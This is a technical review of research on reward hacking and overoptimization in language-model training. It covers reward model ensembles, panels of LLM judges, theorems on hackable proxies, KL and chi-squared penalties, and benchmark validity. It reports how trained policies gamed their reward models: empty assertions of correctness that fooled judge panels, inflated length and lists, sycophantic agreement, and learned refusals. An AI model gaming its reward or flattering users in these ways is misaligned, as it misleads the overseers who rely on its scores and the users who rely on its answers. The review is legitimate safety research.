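Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The illustration below uses a multiple of 0.5, which worked best in their best-of-n tests.

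| Response | True reward | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Bad answer that all members overrate | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lowest score and the variance penalty rank the sound answer above the one that only one member overrates, but the mean does not. No rule helps with the answer that all five members overrate.

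In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the gold reward never declined when the ensemble used its lowest score or a variance penalty. It did decline when the ensemble used the mean score and the researchers had flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. Compared with the average for single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones.

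The ensembles did less well under reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it by itself. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a much stronger penalty, with a β of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. In most cases, adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four helped little.

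The variance penalty worked because it discouraged the policy from moving toward responses on which the ensemble members disagreed. During training with flipped labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

These are strong results for ensembles, but the experimental design favored them. The gold model that defined the true reward also produced the labels, so the labels could contain no systematic human bias, and the flipped ones were wrong at random. In real preference data, raters' habits bias every ensemble member in the same direction.

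### Tests with human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They also varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Each run used different random starting weights and a different sample of the same collection of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

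The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on test data but behaved differently during optimization. Out of 16 responses, the one that scored highest differed between two models from different pretraining runs more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run shared errors. When one of them selected a response, the others rated it higher than models from different runs did.

Accordingly, ensembles of five reward models from separate pretraining runs did best. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the summaries these ensembles selected beat the base policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times, and the ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning achieved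 about half of the modest gain over single models.

Taking the mean usually did as well as any other way of combining the scores, and taking the lowest score did worse, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results. Taking the lowest score also needs care because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. One model could add 10 points to its score for every response to a prompt without changing its predictions, and its score would then never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centered on zero.

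In reinforcement learning, the researchers used a larger T5 reward model to approximate the true reward and trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalty strengths. With weaker penalties, the policies moved further from the base policy, and the larger model's scores sometimes fell. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and rarely with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. But the larger model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. When the researchers used a different language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more reward hacking. An evaluation can share an ensemble's errors, which makes the ensemble look safer than it is.

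The researchers also looked for specific exploits that survived in the separately pretrained ensembles:

- In the assistant task, the share of responses written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected responses.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

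The lists are the most surprising case, because the human comparisons show no preference for them. When the researchers trained a policy on each of the five members alone, three of the policies produced about as many lists as the one trained on the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move far from the training data, to responses where all members generalize in the same mistaken way. Ensembles are known to estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but to be overconfident far from their data.

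The sources of bias described earlier help explain why separate pretraining has only a limited effect. Different seeds can change which reward function a network learns when several fit the comparisons equally well, and how it scores unfamiliar responses. But the raters' habits remain in the comparisons that every model in the ensemble learns from.

### Several models inside one network

A single network can provide much of the benefit of an ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one with three output layers, each of which gives its own score. At 1.3 billion parameters, this design reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model and required little extra computation.

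Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, producing one ordinary network. They had fine-tuned the models from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings and with the data in different orders. On a summarization task, a policy trained on the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model, as judged by the experiment's stand-in for human preference. Averaging six or ten models instead of two kept the policy's quality high for longer, but it still fell eventually.

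Weight averaging works only because the members share the same pretraining, which keeps their weights similar enough to average. It therefore can't use separately pretrained members, which made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. This restriction may be one reason weight averaging did nothing against the planted keyword in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where every member would have learned to associate the keyword with quality.

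Fu and Xue create the variety inside one reward model. Their method, UMM-RM, copies parts of a language model into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a small router chooses which of the other seven to use. After training on human preferences, the method merges the eight into an ordinary network, with 75% of the weight on the expert that is always active. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions that used four or six of the seven routed experts generally reached higher gold rewards than ensembles of four separate reward models, whichever rule combined the scores. They also generally did better than averaging the weights of three models.

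The gold reward still declined after its peak, though it ended well above that of an ordinary reward model. Merging may have removed some of the protection. With six routed experts, the merged model's gold reward reached a higher peak and then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising.

The comparison is encouraging for single networks, but the reward models were weak. The best version of UMM-RM picked the preferred response only 58% to 61% of the time on three tests, where guessing would give 50%. The gold reward model was also trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluated, so it would not have detected any bias in those preferences.

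### A panel that a policy fooled

A developer might try to make the reward models' errors more independent by using language models from different companies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They showed an evaluator each problem with the policy's solution and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, first served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training on the true answers. But when training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

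The solutions had become formulaic, with some containing empty assertions that the answer had to be correct and others repeating the final answer many times. The researchers then used a panel of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward, now averaged over the panel, rose more smoothly, but accuracy again fell late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had found similar empty assertions that most of the panel accepted.

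This is unusually clear evidence of shared error, because the evaluators came from different developers and the true answers were known. The averaging rule also meant that a single firm "No" sharply lowered a solution's score. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the average logarithm is −1.16, which is lower than the −0.69 from four undecided evaluators at 50%. The policy could therefore do well only with solutions that no evaluator firmly rejected.

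The result is limited evidence about reward models in general. The evaluators were mostly small, none had been trained on preferences for this purpose, and one was the policy itself, which changed during training. Stronger evaluators might have rejected the empty phrases.

### Evidence from a different source

Showing the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding the three extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to using the policy as its own evaluator and gave it the correct answer on 10% of the problems, and accuracy remained stable through extended training. With the correct answer on only 1% of problems, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

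One percent is enough because the logarithm gives a confident rejection a very large penalty. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" on a wrong answer from 90% to 99%, which gains about 0.1 points. If the evaluator can see the true answer and puts the probability at 1 in 10,000, the same wrong answer gets −9.2 points, so one such problem in 100 roughly cancels the gain on the other 99. The policy also couldn't tell which problems these were, since only the evaluator saw the answers.

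*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when language-model judges share a doubt, the policy trained on their scores learns to refuse, and that using a jury of judges does not prevent this. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines several judges that apply written criteria and discards the responses on which they disagree most. This reduces the biases of individual judges but not the shared ones. It may also discard cases in which one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the others miss, whereas taking the lowest score would preserve that judge's low score.

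Outside evidence is hard to get for open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the outside measure looks the same as an error shared by all members of an ensemble, because it shifts every member's apparent error by the same amount. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as outside measures, the correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended tasks, a developer checking an ensemble could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two models they used.

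Their tests of ensembles show a small benefit. Four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on 120 GSM8K problems, five judges scored 32 answers per problem, all written by a very weak language model. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for single judges, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

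The argument against a single reward model is therefore an argument against relying on a single body of evidence. Ten networks trained on the same comparisons mostly give a more precise estimate of the preferences in those comparisons, including their biases. One network trained on those comparisons together with checked answers and expert reviews could have less systematic bias than all ten. Penalties from a separate language model, like those of Baldo and colleagues, may help for a similar reason, because that model is used to find patterns across many responses while the reward model scores each one alone. Before adding another model to reduce reward hacking, a developer should ask what new information it would provide.

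## When an imperfect reward can be optimized safely

New evidence makes a reward model more accurate, but some error usually remains, so developers must decide how far to optimize against the model. Some theorems show that even small errors can lead to a bad policy, while others guarantee that the true reward improves as long as the policy stays close enough to the base policy.

### Proxies that never mislead

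*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. The paper proves that if policies may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value.

A reward model can be hackable even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0, so it ranks all three correctly. A policy that always gives B has a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 1. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1.2. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so this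 reward model is hackable.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities. Moving from one policy to another raises some probabilities and lowers others by the same total. The average proxy reward and average true reward rise and fall together under every such change only if the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward, plus a constant. For any other proxy, some change raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. A small version of that change is possible from any policy that gives every response a nonzero probability.

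Skalse and colleagues prove this for tasks with many steps, using how often a policy takes each action in each situation instead of the probability of a response. They assume finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains at least one policy and all small changes to it, so it still applies if developers consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only policies that rarely act at random.

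A hackable reward model need not lead to reward hacking. In the example with three responses, training against the reward model makes A more and more likely, which is what the designers want. The earlier argument about calibration implies that weakening a KL penalty never lowers the true reward of the optimal policy if the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence against the proxy, even though training is unlikely to find such a policy. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

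In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated 30,400 combinations of a small simulated task, a true reward and a proxy. The theorem makes the large majority of these proxies hackable, yet the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of cases. The definition therefore seems to count many proxies as hackable that don't produce this pattern in training. The tasks were grids, trees and random networks with randomly generated rewards, so the percentage doesn't carry over to language models.

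### Restricting the policies

Unhackable proxies become possible when the policy has fewer options. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point, but the proxy ignores the kitchen. If a policy is a list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. A list with a higher proxy reward includes at least one more of the two rooms that count, so leaving out the kitchen can at most reduce its true reward to a tie. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

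Even the first proxy is hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the bedroom, and only half the time, gets a reward of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward function. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward function.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some nontrivial unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. This excludes any set of just two policies, for example, where a proxy that prefers one of them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The corrected theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a reward model learned from comparisons may not be one.

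A developer who will use best-of-n sampling only with n = 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 has just five policies to check. The average proxy reward rises with n, so the reward model is unhackable on this set if the average true reward never falls from one policy to the next. The reward model in the running example, which measures quality correctly but also rewards confidence, would pass this test even up to best-of-60,000, although strong reinforcement learning against it ruins the policy.

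### Small average error, large loss

Reward models are trained to have a low average error, but a low average does not guarantee that optimization is safe, because rare responses barely affect it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the base policy writes one kind of broken response once in 10,000 times. The reward model gives these responses 1 instead of 0 and scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, yet a policy fully optimized against it writes only broken responses.

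Careful optimization can't always avoid a large loss either. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that can draw responses from the base policy and see their probabilities and scores. They measure a method's regret, the amount by which its true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses. Let C be the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of how many times likelier that policy makes them than the base policy does. For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case with regret of at least

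$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

A reward model with a small average error under the base policy can still lead to a much larger loss after optimization. Suppose two kinds of response each appear once in 10,000 times under the base policy. One kind is worth 0.5 and everything else is worth 0, but the reward model scores every response 0, so its root-mean-square error is 0.005. The scores are the same whichever kind is valuable, so in at least one of the two cases, an optimization method guided only by them gives the valuable kind no more than half the time. Its average value is then at least 0.25 below that of a policy that always gives the valuable kind, a shortfall of at least 50 times the reward model's error.

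This kind of regret is a missed improvement and does not necessarily mean that the policy got worse, although the broken responses in the first example do make it worse. In both cases, the problem comes from responses that the base policy almost never produces.

The same quantities also bound the damage. For any policy, the reward model's average error is at most ε√C, where C now compares that policy with the base policy. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the average error of the selected responses is at most 0.03 for best-of-16 but could reach 0.71 for best-of-10,000. A low average error therefore makes light optimization safe, but this protection weakens as the policy moves away from the base policy.

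### Light and heavy tails

The harm rare errors can do depends partly on their size. As described earlier, Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty allows a high true reward if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, while heavy-tailed error can undo the gain.

The proof for heavy tails constructs a policy that exploits extreme errors very rarely. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% adds at least 10 points to its average proxy reward and moves only 0.15 nats from the base policy. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 instead would also add at least 10 points, but move the policy only 0.0003 nats. The other responses hardly change, so the true reward stays near the base policy's level. If the errors followed a normal distribution with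 a standard deviation of 1, moving 0.15 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.55 points.

Because such policies exist, a KL penalty can't rule out useless solutions when errors are heavy-tailed, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on the details of training, and they point out that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure.

In the formula for the optimal policy, an error of N multiplies a response's weight by exp(N/β). If N has light tails and is independent of the true reward, this factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. As long as that average is finite, the policy reaches the same true reward as if it had trained on the true reward at the same β, but it uses more KL divergence.

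Besides sampling responses from a Llama model, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that score extremely highly on Starling 7B-alpha, one of their two reward models. A policy that wrote the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is further evidence of light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

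Light tails don't make the running example safe to optimize. Its true reward is q − 0.4c², where q is quality and c is confidence, and its proxy reward is q + 0.5c, so the error is 0.5c + 0.4c². Because c is normally distributed, extreme errors become rare exponentially fast, which makes the error light-tailed. The true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. The example meets every condition in the theorem's formal statement, yet its true reward eventually falls without limit.

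The formal statement leaves out independence, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the theorem requires it. The running example violates this condition because extreme confidence lowers the true reward and raises the error. The two have a correlation of −0.37 under the base policy, so the theorem doesn't apply. It may not apply to real reward models either, because their errors probably also depend on quality.

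Optimization can fail to keep improving the true reward even when the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none, so extreme scores come almost entirely from the noisy, middling responses. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true reward, but the limit is 1, because the best of the middling responses need the smallest error to reach an extreme score. Either way, the average true reward stops improving, whereas with independent noise it would rise without limit.

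Dependence is sometimes harmless, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a true reward and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. If the true reward has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average true reward changes with the score at the rate

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, the average true reward changes linearly with the score. The slope is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error, so selecting for higher scores keeps raising the average true reward. In the running example, the average true reward eventually falls as the score rises.

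The thickness of the error's tails is also a poor guide on its own to whether optimization is safe when error and quality depend on each other. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tails of the error determine whether too much optimization is merely useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest on the worst responses. Quality averages 1 before selection. Among responses that score above 100, it averages about 0.0001 when the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 0.000001 when it is 1/x³. The lighter tail lowers quality more because a large error is then an even stronger sign of a bad response.

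### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a different kind of theorem, which assumes only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the base policy. It requires no assumption about independence or the shape of the errors. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. By this definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the base policy's isn't reward hacking.

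To derive their guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled true reward z and the rescaled proxy z̃. The difference z̃ − ρz then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − ρ². Let w be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is

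$$\chi^2 = E_{\pi_0}\!\left[(w-1)^2\right]$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

$$E_\pi[\tilde z - \rho z] = E_{\pi_0}\!\left[(w-1)(\tilde z - \rho z)\right] \le \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

and rearranging this gives the guarantee:

$$E_\pi[z] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(E_\pi[\tilde z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The true reward has improved if the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, is larger than the square root in this formula. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the square root of the chi-squared divergence during training. This penalizes unusual responses much more heavily than a KL penalty does. Both divergences are averages over responses, and a response that has become 1,000 times as likely enters the KL average as 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and the chi-squared average as 999.

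The same algebra shows that a little optimization is safe for a single prompt when the correlation ρ is positive. Suppose the policy changes each response's probability in proportion to its score, so that w = 1 + kz̃ for a small positive k. The average true reward then rises by exactly kρ standard deviations, whatever biases the reward model has. Probabilities can't be negative, which limits k. If the lowest score is two standard deviations below the mean, k can be at most 0.5, so a correlation of 0.78 gives a gain of at most 0.39 standard deviations.

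The running example also has a correlation of 0.78 under the base policy. With the usual KL penalty, the guarantee covers that policy only for the first 0.8 nats. But in the example, the true reward keeps rising until 15.6 nats and stays above the base policy's until 62.5. The guarantee ends so early because it has to hold for every true reward with the same correlation, including far worse ones than the example's.

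Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out that worst case exactly:

$$\rho\,E_\pi[\tilde z] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E_\pi[\tilde z]^2}$$

This bound is higher than the first but positive in exactly the same cases. They train policies to maximize it, and so to do as well as possible under the least favorable true reward that fits the known correlation. In the running example, the largest improvement any policy can guarantee this way is about 0.6 points out of a possible 2.5.

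The guarantee can also fail to support any change, even when an improvement is obvious. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, one prompt comes up two thirds of the time and has a good response (proxy 1, true reward 1) and a bad one (proxy 0, true reward −1). The other prompt has a single response (proxy −1, true reward 0). The base policy picks between the first prompt's two responses with equal probability, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.5. Always choosing the good response improves both rewards, but the bound stays below zero. This is because most of the variation in the proxy is between the two prompts, and a policy can't affect which prompt comes up. The correlation on the first prompt alone is 1.

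### How well the penalty works

Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties in five settings. In one, they trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them is small compared with the variation between training runs. These results are for each penalty at its best strength, which a developer would find harder to identify without access to the true reward.

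In three simulations, the researchers could also train on the true reward to see how much improvement was possible. With the best chi-squared penalty, the policy achieved about 84% of that improvement in traffic control and 86% in managing the blood sugar of patients with diabetes, but only 16% in choosing pandemic restrictions. Without a penalty, the policy performed far worse than the base policy in all three.

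In tasks with many steps, the penalty's effect can depend on whether it applies to changes in each choice the policy makes or to changes in the situations it reaches. Small changes in insulin dose, for example, can add up to very different blood sugar levels. In the insulin simulation, penalizing changes in the situations reached led to improvement over the base policy, but penalizing changes in each choice did not. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

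### What early stopping gives up

Developers can also limit optimization by ending training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids a decline in true reward. They treat rewards as directions in the space of possible behavior and measure the disagreement between two rewards as the angle between them. If the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy, any change in behavior within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward. Beyond 60 degrees, the true reward could fall, so a cautious developer stops training there.

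The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, so it will also stop some runs that would have kept improving. In the running example, a developer who knows only the correlation and stops as soon as the guarantee ends gains 1.0 points. Stopping at the actual peak would gain 2.5 points, but finding that peak requires reliable measurements of the true reward during training.

### What pessimistic scoring gives up

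Pessimistic methods keep optimizing but give less credit to high scores that may be wrong. Huang and colleagues propose one for choosing among sampled responses. It sets a score threshold, rejects responses below it, and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold.

This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. The weights grow linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty they grow exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as under the base policy. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the limit is about 22,000 times.

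With the right β, the method's regret is at most a constant times ε√C, which is the best possible in general. For a fixed β, drawing more samples never pushes the true reward below a guaranteed level. Best-of-n has no such guarantee, and in the worst case its regret grows with √n.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base policy.

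| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented a loss but brought no clear gain. With the two strongest, it reduced performance slightly or not at all. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the researchers chose the best β for each task. The results still fit the theory, since pessimism helped most when the reward model was poor.

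The drawback of pessimism is greatest for responses that are both rare and excellent, because the penalty depends on how rarely the base policy writes a response, whether or not its high score is deserved. If the base policy writes an excellent proof once in 10,000 attempts and the reward model correctly gives it a high score, a cap of 11 raises its frequency to only about one in 900.

### Containing a bias without removing it

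None of these safeguards corrects the reward model. In the earlier sycophancy example, agreement with a user's false belief rises from 10% to 94% under a KL penalty with a β of 0.1, and to 55% under a chi-squared penalty of the same strength. At a β of 0.05, agreement reaches 100% even with the chi-squared penalty.

The guarantee from correlation covers only the average true reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still become more sycophantic, as long as its other improvements outweigh the harm. A developer who cares about sycophancy in particular has to limit it separately.

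The theorem of Skalse and colleagues comes closest to proving the strongest reading of the claim, that no single reward model can eliminate reward hacking. It shows that a reward model ranks some pair of policies wrongly if it differs from the true reward by more than a change of scale and a constant. But it doesn't prove that every learned reward model differs in this way, or that training will ever move a policy from the better member of such a pair to the worse one, and light optimization often won't.

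So a biased reward model can be safe to use within limits that depend on the base policy, the method and the amount of optimization. A reward model that worked well for best-of-16 may fail when reused for a long reinforcement learning run. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before release.

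## What tests and experiments can show

Validating a reward model requires a set of responses to score, and validating a policy also requires a way to measure how good its responses are. The choice of responses and the choice of measure both limit what a test can show about bias and reward hacking.

### Benchmarks of reward models

Most tests of a reward model measure how often it scores the better response higher on a fixed audit distribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that after a developer repairs a known bias, no score calculated from the audit responses can reliably distinguish a repair that removed the bias from one that shifted optimization to another bias or lowered quality. This holds even if the score uses the original reward model, the repaired one, the measured features and the true reward.

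The proof uses three features called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, but the reward model adds up all three. In the audit responses, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so a regression gives the right coefficient for length and the repair subtracts the length term exactly. The proof keeps all of this fixed and changes only how length correlates with confidence and quality in the base policy's responses.

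As in the earlier example of one bias replacing another, optimization shifts a feature's average by 1/β times its covariance with the reward. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes average quality by −1/β times the covariance of length and quality, and the same rule holds for confidence. With a β of 0.5, four base policies give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome of the repair |
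|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +1 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

The repair raises the reward model's accuracy on pairs of audit responses from 70% to 75% whichever base policy the developer uses, but it lowers quality for two of the four policies. In the paper's own version, length and confidence have a correlation of 0.5 in the two middle cases, so confidence falls. The version here reverses the sign of that correlation, and the proof still works, but confidence replaces length.

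The result of a test that never involves the base policy can't depend on that policy, so the theorem's proof only needs a repair whose effect does depend on it. The same reasoning applies to an unrepaired reward model. Suppose that in some base policy's responses, quality has a correlation of −0.6 with both length and confidence, which are unrelated to each other. The covariance of quality with the unrepaired reward is then 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training lowers quality from the start, although the model still ranks 70% of the audit pairs correctly.

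The theorem assumes that the audit responses don't come from the base policy, which is usually true of public benchmarks. If they do come from the base policy, a developer who knows β can use the reweighting described earlier to estimate the result of training, though not always reliably.

A companion theorem shows that the developer can classify the outcome by also testing responses from the policies trained on the original and the repaired reward model. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since each outcome is a combination of changes in true reward and in the other biased features, and the developer can measure both on those responses. The classification therefore depends on having a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the features to track, and it misses any bias that isn't on the list. It also compares only averages, so a policy that became more confident on medical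 questions and less confident on legal ones might show no change.

For practical use, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing with best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, using at least two base policies from different model families and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This is sensible advice, but a passing result applies only to the amount of optimization the developer tried.

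### How well benchmark scores predict the policy

The theorem proves that benchmark scores can fail to predict the results of training, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model had to pick the one good response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling and were a useful but less reliable guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model wasn't always the best choice. This is an example of the dependence on the base policy that the theorem describes.

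A reward model can score highly and still have large biases. Skywork-Llama-8B topped Malik and colleagues' ranking with 84.1 out of 100, but *One Bias After Another* found that it reacted strongly to hedging and to the order of options.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared four reward models of 13 or 70 billion parameters, two trained on UltraFeedback and two on a mixture of datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Average performance, best-of-n | Average performance, reinforcement learning |
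|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

In one experiment, the reward model with the best benchmark score produced the weakest policy under reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites this as evidence that audit scores fail to predict how well policies perform. But the four policies compared were only 1.2 points apart, so the result is equally consistent with the choice among decent reward models making little difference.

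Other comparisons are mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that the scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but that a model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more for the trained policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compared three benchmarks. The best had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning and 0.26 with best-of-n. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison covered only six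 reward models, so these figures are very imprecise.

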